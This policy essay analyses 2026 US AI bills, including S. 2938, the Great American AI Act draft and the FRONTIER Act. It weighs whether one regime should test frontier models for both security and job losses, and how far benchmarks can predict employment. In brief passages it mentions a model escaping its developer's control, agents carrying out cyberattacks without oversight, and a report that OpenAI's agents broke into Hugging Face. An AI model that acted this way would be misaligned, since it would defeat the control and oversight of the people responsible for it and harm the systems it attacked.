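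Neither of them applies this argument to employment, but it is easy to extend. A developer that has just spent billions of dollars training a model wants to sell it before rivals catch up. If it needs the government's agreement first, officials can ask for something in return, such as data on how customers use the model, a slower launch in call centres or money for retraining. The government has less bargaining power once the model is on sale, because withdrawing it would hurt the thousands of businesses that depend on it. The export controls of June 2026 give this some support. During that episode, which had taken its best models off the market, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and quick reports of jailbreaks.

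S. 2938 would provide very little of this power. The department could demand only "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", so it could not ask for a retraining fund. A developer that supplied that material would be free to release its model.

The duty to provide information might be useful, though. It continues after a model goes on sale and extends to "other aspects" of the AI system, so officials might be able to use it to obtain records of the tasks for which businesses use a model. Economists would learn more from such records than from a ticked box on a layoff notice. But the Energy Department would hold the records, and the bill does not require it to share them with the Labor Department.

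Another Senate proposal would give officials more bargaining power. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies as well as the power to block releases. A power over "unsafe" models would matter for employment only if the law counted job losses as a lack of safety, which would go far beyond the word's usual meaning.

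The best reply to the bargaining argument is that Congress can act without developers' consent. It can tax developers to fund retraining, and it can require developers and employers to report how businesses use AI. Both measures can cover models already on sale. Congress can also put pressure on developers over security after a model's release. Hawley plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design if, for example, one of their agents shuts down a bank.

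Someone who favours a release condition could argue that Congress is slow and that officials could strike a deal over each new model, but the terms would depend on who was negotiating and how badly the company needed to launch. Businesses that use AI would also find it harder to plan. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, warns that if developers and customers cannot predict when the government will restrict a model, they "will plan around that uncertainty". Developers might delay releases, and customers might keep American models out of important work.

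The letter's complaint is about restrictions based on unpublished requirements, so a clear statute would resolve much of it. But a release condition based on "significant erosion" of labour markets would not be clear. Bargaining power is a good reason to make security testing compulsory, because some developers might otherwise refuse a test that cannot be run without their cooperation. It is a much weaker reason to make the test cover effects on jobs.

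### When compensation is not enough

The case for separate instruments relied on the idea that money can make up for much of what a displaced worker loses. Hawley rejects this in the same essay, arguing that work gives people independence and a place in society, and that a universal basic income would not replace work: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." If Hawley is right, the translator who loses a job at 58 has suffered a harm that money cannot repair, and there is more reason to prevent it.

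Many people who have lost a job would agree with Hawley about this. But it is an argument for helping people find other work, and a release condition is a poor way to do that. Delaying a model would protect the translator only until a similar one became available. Wage subsidies, apprenticeships and public jobs could offer both an income and something to do. Hawley's own answer on jobs is for the government to understand the labour market and "commit resources to helping working people adapt to it". The government could do both without testing the model.

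A larger claim is that mass unemployment could itself threaten national security. Officials in the Trump administration have reportedly debated in private whether AI could destabilise the economy, and US trade law already lets officials consider unemployment when they investigate whether imports threaten national security. If job losses could bring down a government, a test for job losses would be a kind of security test. The opening section of S. 2938 lists "national security" and "healthy labor and other markets" as separate things at risk, so the bill does not go this far.

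There is some historical support for the claim that mass unemployment can threaten a country's political order. About six million Germans were registered as unemployed in early 1932. That July the Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote, up from less than 3 per cent four years earlier. Unemployment was not the only cause. The United States kept its constitution even though about a quarter of its labour force was out of work in 1933. The two governments' responses may explain part of the difference. The US government hired millions of people for public works and in 1935 created the unemployment insurance system that it still has.

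Even if unemployment becomes a danger to the state, the remedies may still be economic. An epidemic can also weaken a country, but intelligence agencies do not usually run vaccination programmes. Treating layoffs as a security threat could bring secrecy and emergency powers into decisions about ordinary businesses, and could lead officials to worry most about the workers most likely to riot.

It is also uncertain whether AI will cause unemployment on this scale. The Economic Policy Institute's *New report explains how policymakers can empower workers* concluded in 2024 that mass joblessness was highly unlikely, because there was no compelling evidence that AI differed enough from earlier technologies to cause it. AI models can now do much longer and harder tasks, so that judgement deserves less weight. The argument from stability is strongest if job losses outpace benefits, but slowing AI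 down in response would be a much bigger step than adding a jobs test to a security review.

### Whether Congress would leave workers behind

A more practical argument for covering both effects in one regime is that Congress may drop a separate labour measure, as it did with Trade Adjustment Assistance. The history of one 2026 House proposal makes this plausible.

In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the draft's four titles, which cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. On July 23 the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen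 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, mentions risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but no measure for workers.

The sponsors may still intend to introduce the workforce title later. One of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "only the first step". But once the security part has passed, the people who mainly wanted that part will have less reason to support the workforce title.

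This is good evidence that lawmakers leave labour measures behind, but it doesn't show that a single law prevents this. The June draft covered both effects in one document, yet the July bill omitted the workforce title, which the sponsors could easily leave out because it was self-contained. The labour clause in S. 2938 would be harder to remove because it is part of the definition of what the Energy Department must test for. This is probably the best argument for a single instrument as opposed to a single law.

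Even so, officials can neglect a clause that is still in force. A team with 90 days to set up a programme would start with the dangers it knew how to test, and jobs might get a paragraph in the annual report to Congress. That could be worse for workers than having no clause at all, because members asked about layoffs could say they had already dealt with the problem.

Separate bills have not done noticeably worse than the combined one. Senator Banks's PREPARE Act, one of the six that GovAI assessed, has had a Senate hearing, where witnesses largely supported its emphasis on better data, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*. Its co-sponsor John Hickenlooper presented it as a way to improve policymaking rather than as regulation of AI, which makes it easier for a Republican senator to support. As of June 2026, Legisletter recorded no action on the combined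 bill, S. 2938, since it was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

Senator Blackburn's draft suggests that even supporters of the Energy Department programme do not expect it to track jobs. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* puts the programme in one title, while another title would require quarterly reports on jobs to the Labor Department, much like those in Hawley and Warner's bill.

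### What worker groups ask for

If a combined test protected workers best, one might expect unions to ask for it. The clearest statement of what they want is a spring 2026 letter to Congress, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute organised the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. Forty organisations signed at first and two joined later. They include the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, along with civil-rights groups and several organisations that work on AI safety.

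The letter asks for workers to be central to any broad federal law on AI. It does not mention testing models before release. The harms it describes come from employers' use of AI and include discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to families' economic stability. It also praises members of Congress for separate bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data. The signatories therefore want any broad federal AI law to include worker protections alongside its other rules, but they do not ask for a single regulatory instrument.

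That position is sensible given the harms they list. A test at the Energy Department would not stop a warehouse from using software to time its workers' toilet breaks, because the harm depends on how the warehouse uses it. The position is also consistent with supporting S. 2938. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter and also welcomed the bill.

The signatories also want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can protect workers further. This helps explain why unions opposed the draft Great American AI Act, which included a title on the workforce but would have overridden state laws. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry.

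*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that leaders of the AFL-CIO's member unions called for significant rules on AI at the federation's convention in June, and that its president, Liz Shuler, complained of "a dearth of leadership" from elected officials. But a single federal regime could leave workers worse off if it replaced state rules that bind their employers with a vague clause on labour markets.

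## The case for one law with separate parts

Someone who accepts most of the case for separate instruments may still worry that Congress will create the one for security and forget the one for workers. The middle position addresses this worry by keeping the tools and agencies separate but linking them through a single statute, evidence shared by the Commerce and Labor Departments, or a congressional committee that oversees both.

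The fullest attempt at such a law is the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Its first title governs frontier models, and its second covers education and the labour market.

### How the draft divides the work

Title I would establish CAISI in law and have it license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire one of these auditors. Twice a year the auditor would examine the developer's unredacted records, then tell CAISI whether the developer was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The developer would still decide when to release a model, but the Attorney General could sue to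 make it comply with the law.

The most ambitious part of Title II is a set of employment forecasts. The Labor Secretary would choose at least 15 occupations for closer study. For each one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics or another body would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true number should fall inside it about 60 per cent of the time. Once the real figures were available, the department would score the forecasts and publish the results. It would also compare the forecasts with those produced by cheaper methods, such as extending past trends or asking a language model. Congress would then have some idea of how far to trust the forecasts before making any funding depend on them.

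| Part | Title I | Labour-market sections of Title II |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on the largest | Mainly federal agencies; also employers planning mass layoffs |
| What triggers it | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the company's revenue | Reporting dates, or a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor |
| What information it needs | The developer's internal records | Surveys, payroll data and whatever companies volunteer |
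| What it can order | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation | A statement in the layoff notice |
| Who runs it | CAISI, with the Attorney General | The Labor Department, with help from the Census Bureau, NIST and the National Science Foundation |
| New money | $100 million a year for three years | About $53.5 million in total over five years |

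The two titles differ greatly in strength. The labour-market sections would not pay displaced workers anything. The subtitle on "adjustment assistance" provides $1 million to study how a rapid assistance programme might work, including how officials could identify workers displaced by AI. A separate report would set out options such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a worker has to take a lower-paid job.

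Studying a benefit before creating it is reasonable when nobody knows how to decide who qualifies. But the study could take two years, and Congress would then have to pass another law. A worker who lost a job in the meantime would have gained little from Congress covering security and employment in the same statute.

### Why job losses are not a catastrophic risk

The auditors would look only for catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control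 of its developer or user.

Suppose insurers use a model to replace 25,000 claims clerks who each earned $50,000. The clerks would lose $1.25 billion in wages in the first year, which is more than the financial threshold. But lost wages are not damage to property in the ordinary sense, and even if a court accepted that they were, an insurer's lawful, supervised use of a model is not on the list.

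The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, moves the definition even further from employment. The deaths or damage must arise from a single incident, whereas displacement usually results from thousands of decisions by different employers. The bill also excludes a fall in share value from property damage, so a company could not count as a victim merely because AI had made its business less valuable.

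The July definition is wider on security than the June one. The June draft covered cyberattacks that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight, but its clause about helping people make weapons did not mention cyber weapons. The draft might therefore not have covered a criminal who used a model's advice to write malicious software. The July bill adds cyber weapons to that clause.

Supporters of one law with separate parts have no reason to object to leaving job losses out of the definition, because the workforce title was meant to deal with them. An auditor who can check safeguards against bioweapons has no special knowledge of the job market for claims clerks.

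Both versions ask auditors whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. An auditor could count the money insurers save on labour as a benefit, but could not count the clerks' lost wages as a catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably did not intend this. If they kept the test, they could avoid the problem by telling auditors to exclude those savings.

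### Whether the two titles would share evidence

A joint law has a further advantage if the people testing models can help the people forecasting employment. Section 245 of the June draft comes closest to arranging this. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, would run a prize competition for benchmarks that measure how well AI can automate or assist with particular tasks or occupations. The competition would be mainly for improving forecasts of how AI will affect workers and what retraining they will need. NIST would have to consult the Labor Department and could spend $7 million over five years.

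The section also directs NIST to guard against two common faults in AI benchmarks. A model's training data may have included the questions, so that its score reflects memorization more than ability. Or the test may be so easy that every new model soon scores near the maximum, and the scores no longer distinguish between models.

Other sections would put the results to use. For example, a prize-winning benchmark might show that new models could do much more of a paralegal's work than models from the year before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could use that result in its forecast for the occupation. States would have to consider the forecasts when they updated their lists of occupations in demand, which help determine what training they fund. A college might then receive less money for paralegal courses and more for others.

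However, Section 245 would pay people to build and maintain benchmarks without assigning anyone to run them on new models or requiring developers to supply models for testing. The first forecasts might also be due before anyone had produced a usable test, because NIST would have 270 days to start the competition and the forecasts would be due about five months later.

The other labour-data sections do even less to connect the two titles. Under Section 243, the Labor Department's new research hub would work with the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The section does not list CAISI, but it would allow any federal employee to be lent to the hub, so a CAISI evaluator could spend a year there. Section 244 would track how workers move between occupations, Section 247 would add questions about AI to five federal surveys, and Section 248 would set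 standards for the data. None of these would draw on model testing. Sections 243, 244 and 247 also provide no new money.

Section 246 concerns the same companies as Title I. AI developers and the businesses that use their models could share anonymised records of how people use AI at work, and the Labor Department would publish the totals. Because sharing would be voluntary, a statistician could not require a developer to disclose which jobs its model was doing, even though an auditor checking the same model for weapons risk could demand the developer's internal records.

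One reason to treat the two kinds of effect differently is that companies may be more candid with statisticians who cannot punish them, and the draft bars officials from using the shared data in enforcement. But the draft could have made the sharing compulsory while keeping each company's answers secret, at least for the few developers that already had to open their records to an auditor.

CAISI would take part in a Labor Department workshop on how to carry out the law. It would also draw up, with the department's advice, a list of occupations to prioritise for training. That list would cover jobs needed for "the advancement and deployment" of AI, so it would help data centres find electricians more than it would help paralegals find other work. CAISI might also be unable to share some of what it knows, because it would need companies' consent to publish what they told it, whereas the employment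 forecasts would have to include details of their data and methods.

The draft therefore does little to connect the two subjects beyond putting them in the same document. The labour-market sections appear to have been written for a different bill. Three of them refer to public comments collected "under section 101", but Section 101 of the draft contains only definitions, and Section 241 covers the comments. The most likely source is Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which was introduced six months earlier and contains most of the same measures.

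### What happened to the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Union leaders also objected.

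Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions alone as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Obernolte's office described the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, which suggests that the sponsors had not given up on the other provisions.

The new bill raised the threshold for the heaviest duties. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need a licensed organisation to assess its handling of catastrophic risk. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly independent audit of whether it was following its own plan. A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would write the rules.

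In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for a committee to take up the bill in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

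Trahan published a revised version in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Obernolte has not formally joined it but is still talking with Trahan. Trahan's version is now one of three competing proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model harmed outsiders by doing something unintended.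 The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues describe no measures for workers in any of the three. Government evaluators inside a company would be well placed to run automation benchmarks, but Congress would have to tell them to do so and let them share the results.

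The FRONTIER Act left out the workforce title, but most of the title's labour-market sections have a close counterpart in Banks's bill. Banks is a Republican, so the ideas may have better prospects there than in a bill that now has no Republican lead sponsor. However, the workforce provisions are no longer attached to a law that AI companies and security officials might have wanted enough to accept those provisions as well.

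### Pre-emption of state law

The most disputed clause in the June draft concerned the states. For three years, no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law in this way when Congress wants a single national rule. The clause was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

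The pre-emption clause would have left states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so its text only partly supports unions' fear that it would take protections away from workers. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers that file mass-layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI, and that law would almost certainly have survived. The clause mainly threatened laws on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

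The hard cases are laws that apply to a product before anyone uses it. FPF notes that some states require documents or risk assessments before deployment for systems later used in employment. If a state made the developer of a hiring tool test it for racial bias before selling it, the developer could argue that the state was regulating how the model was built, and the state could answer that it was regulating a product for employers. Courts would have had to decide, and they might not have done so before the three years ended.

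The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. Representative Lori Trahan says the new version covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and left states their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, then backed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower clause in a statement kept by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw an improvement too, but said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the clause still needed work. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

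The main benefit of the June draft to AI companies was that one national rule would replace many state ones, and Congress could have asked for more help for workers in return. Now that pre-emption has been dropped, the companies have less reason to accept new costs in a joint law. But unions have lost their main reason to oppose a federal bill, so it should be easier to write a workforce title that they would support.

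### Do joint bills fail, or do split bills abandon workers?

One reading of these events is that joint bills are too hard to pass. The June draft covered so much that almost everyone in Congress could find something to dislike, and it fell under the jurisdiction of many committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, and a bill that changed the rules on layoff notices would normally also go to Education and Workforce. Each extra committee can delay a bill or demand changes. Subramanyam said in the July announcement that the sponsors needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress".

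This reading is doubtful because the sponsors removed the workforce title and narrowed pre-emption at the same time. The groups that began supporting the bill cited pre-emption and auditing as their reasons. Public Knowledge might have supported a joint bill with the same narrow pre-emption clause.

Splitting the bill has not produced a law either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If even single-subject bills stall, trying to do too much is unlikely to be the reason.

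The other reading is that lawmakers abandon workers when they split the bills. When the sponsors could save only part of their draft, they kept the frontier title. Five months later, the leading proposals still concentrate on dangerous models. The executive branch has also continued to act only on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which is much of what Title I would have required. No similar order has provided for the Labor Department forecasts.

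However, members of Congress are still writing bills for workers. Senator Mark Kelly's AI fund and Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment reforms both came after July, and both would do far more for a person without a job than anything in the June draft. It would be fair to say that Congress had abandoned workers if it passed a frontier law and then let those bills die, but so far it has passed neither the frontier law nor the workers' bills.

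An older fight over trade is more informative because Congress tried both a combined bill and separate ones. In 2015 the Senate passed a single bill that gave President Obama new trade-negotiating powers and renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance. The House voted on the two parts separately, and both had to pass. Many Democrats who supported the assistance voted against it to stop the negotiating powers, and on June 12 it lost by 302 votes to 126. Congressional leaders then separated the measures and moved the assistance into a different trade bill. Obama had signed both by the end of the month.

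The joint bill failed because opponents of one half could defeat it by attacking the other. Splitting the bill worked because the leaders had promised a vote on the assistance and then held it. Workers lost out later, when Congress let the assistance programme lapse in 2022, because nobody needed a new trade deal that year badly enough to agree to help for workers in exchange.

The expiry dates in a joint law may matter more than whether it begins as one bill or two. Under the June draft, CAISI's authority, the rules for developers and the pre-emption clause would all have ended after three years, the research hub after four and the forecasts after five. When the frontier rules came up for renewal, the workforce programmes would still have been running, so their supporters would have had less reason to insist on renewing everything together. By the time those programmes expired, Congress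 might already have settled the frontier rules. If all the dates matched, supporters of each half would have to negotiate with each other.

Congress could also write a firmer link into the law, for example by delaying any pre-emption of state law until it had funded the workforce programmes. This would give companies a reason to lobby for the funding, but it would also give opponents of pre-emption a reason to block that funding, much as House Democrats did in 2015.

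### Who in Congress would watch both

Two agencies can work separately and still answer to the same legislators, but at present they mostly would not. The June draft would have created both agencies' programmes in a single law, yet no committee would have received reports from both. CAISI would have sent its annual report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, while the Labor Department would have reported to the House Education and Workforce Committee and the Senate committee that handles health, education and labour.

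Senators John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen have proposed new committees on AI. Hickenlooper's would be a select committee, and Van Hollen's would be a joint committee with members from both chambers. Chairs of existing committees have objected. They have an obvious interest in keeping control of AI bills, but they also have a practical argument. The Commerce and labour committees already have staff who know the agencies and the law, and a new committee would add another step for bills that are already moving slowly.

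The effect of either proposal would depend on whether the new committee could write bills. The House created a select committee on global warming in 2007 over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. The select committee could hold hearings and publish reports, but Energy and Commerce kept the power to draft climate law. A new Republican majority closed the select committee in 2011. The Joint Economic Committee, which Congress set up in 1946 to study employment and the wider economy, cannot send bills to the floor either.

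The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, handled almost all nuclear legislation in both chambers for three decades, and its members became experts. Critics came to see it as too close to the industry and the officials it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee with the same powers might develop the same fault, particularly if it spent most of its time in classified briefings with a few large developers. Members who joined because they cared about jobs would have to make sure the committee also heard from employers and unions.

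A committee that only held hearings would be less powerful but easier to create. It could question the director of CAISI and the Commissioner of Labor Statistics together about what the latest models could do and whether hiring had changed in the occupations most exposed to them. Existing committees could already do this by holding joint hearings, without giving up control of a bill.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills or committee proposals that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be proposed again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so new chairs will decide whether to share their authority over AI, and they will have the same reasons to refuse as the current chairs.

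## Whether a test before release can say anything about jobs

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test models for harm to labour markets. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have paid for benchmarks of how well AI does particular jobs. Both proposals depend on officials being able to learn something about employment by examining a model. How much they can learn determines whether a testing regime should cover effects on jobs.

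### From a test score to a lost job

Suppose a new model can write market-research reports. A test can show that the model produces a good report at least some of the time. An employer also needs it to be reliable, because if one report in ten contains an invented figure, somebody has to check every report.

The employer then has to compare the cost of using the model with a researcher's salary. The model itself may be cheap, but the firm also pays for checking its work, for connecting it to the firm's records and for the mistakes that get through. Even when the total is well below the salary, firms may take years to adopt the model. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Individuals have adopted AI faster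 than companies. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). None of these figures measures how much work people hand over to AI.

A firm that uses AI may not need fewer people, either. Its managers have to reorganise the work before they can run a department with a smaller staff, and they may prefer to give people other work in the time saved. If reports become cheaper, clients may order more of them, and the firm could then need more researchers than before.

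Some invented numbers show how much these later steps matter. Suppose 100,000 people write market-research reports and each report takes 100 hours of work. A test shows that a new model can do 60 per cent of that work. A firm that adopts the model still needs 40 hours from its researchers, plus 10 hours to check what the model has done, so each report now takes 50 hours. Let *a* be the share of reports that come from firms using the model, and let *D* be the number of reports sold, compared with the number before. The number of researchers needed is then

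100,000 × *D* × (1 − 0.5*a*).

How much sales rise depends on the clients. Large companies that already commission a report for every product might not order many more, but small shops that could never afford one might start buying them.

| Share of reports from firms using the model | Change in reports sold | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up 5% | 99,750 |
| 80% | Up 20% | 72,000 |
| 80% | Up two-thirds | 100,000 |
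| 80% | Doubled | 120,000 |

The test result is the same in every row. When few firms have adopted the model, researcher employment hardly changes. Once most of them have, 28,000 researchers could lose their jobs, or the occupation could grow by 20,000.

A better test score would not be enough to predict the effect on jobs. Suppose the next model can do 70 per cent of the work and still needs 10 hours of checking. Each report would take 40 hours, and the number of researchers in the last row would fall from 120,000 to 104,000. That is a large change, but the second and fourth rows differ by 48,000 jobs solely because clients buy different numbers of reports.

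The totals also don't show who gets the jobs. If the model does the tasks that firms used to give to beginners, the occupation could grow to 120,000 people while firms hire hardly any graduates.

### The shorter chain from a cyber test to an attack

A cyber test gives a more direct warning. Officials can have the model attack a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. If it does, an attacker needs access to the model, a target that runs the same software and a reason to attack. Nobody has to reorganise a business, and one criminal group can do a great deal of damage even if no other group uses the model.

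Regulators still can't tell from the score how many attacks will follow. Criminals who make good money from stolen passwords may see no need for new methods, and a model's safeguards may stop some of those who try to use it for attacks. Patching is hard to predict too. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack in May 2017, but many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed it. The number of successful break-ins could even fall if defenders get a powerful model first and quickly fix the flaws it finds.

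A high score on a cyber test can therefore be followed by more or fewer attacks, just as a high score on a work test can be followed by job losses or gains. The cyber test is more useful because officials can act on it without knowing which will happen. Giving banks and hospitals a month to patch their software is worthwhile even if an attack is only plausible, and it delays the developer's release only briefly. Market researchers have no comparable precaution, because a month's notice would do little for them.

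### What tests of work measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of task that AI can manage. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

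*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

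METR gives several reasons why this does not show that a model can take over three days of somebody's job. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a project, and an experienced employee would need less time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear goals that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that are harder to check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

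Results also vary widely around the average. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm deciding whether to replace someone would need to know which group that person's tasks fell into.

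Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become as short as about 12 or as long as about 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that equal multiples do not represent equal progress. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

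The gap between these tasks and ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert another index into time horizons, and the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could have completed. Even if the true ratio were only five, a regulator who treated the benchmark as a measure of office work would greatly overestimate the length of office tasks that AI can complete.

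#### Benchmarks built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of occupations. Its 1,320 tasks come from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer. When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2025, the best models matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. That December, Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discussed a win rate of 70.9 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current score would probably be higher.

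The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a harder test. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That is an average of about 25 hours and $600 a project. An AI agent has to complete the whole project, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

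When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. The testers capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, so cost would have deterred few clients.

An official setting a pass mark for employment at the end of 2025 could have chosen either benchmark. The score of 70.9 per cent on GDPval suggested that AI was about to take over a great deal of professional work, while the score of 2.5 per cent on the index suggested that it was far from doing so. Both were reasonable measurements of different things. GDPval gives a model a well-defined piece of work and the files it needs, while many projects in the index require it to operate design or video software for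 hours.

The index also shows how poorly results on one kind of test predict results on another. METR's method is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety checked this on freelance projects, success rates did not fall as the projects got longer. The models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but could finish in a few minutes some coding that takes a person hours. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore very little evidence of how well AI can do an architect's work.

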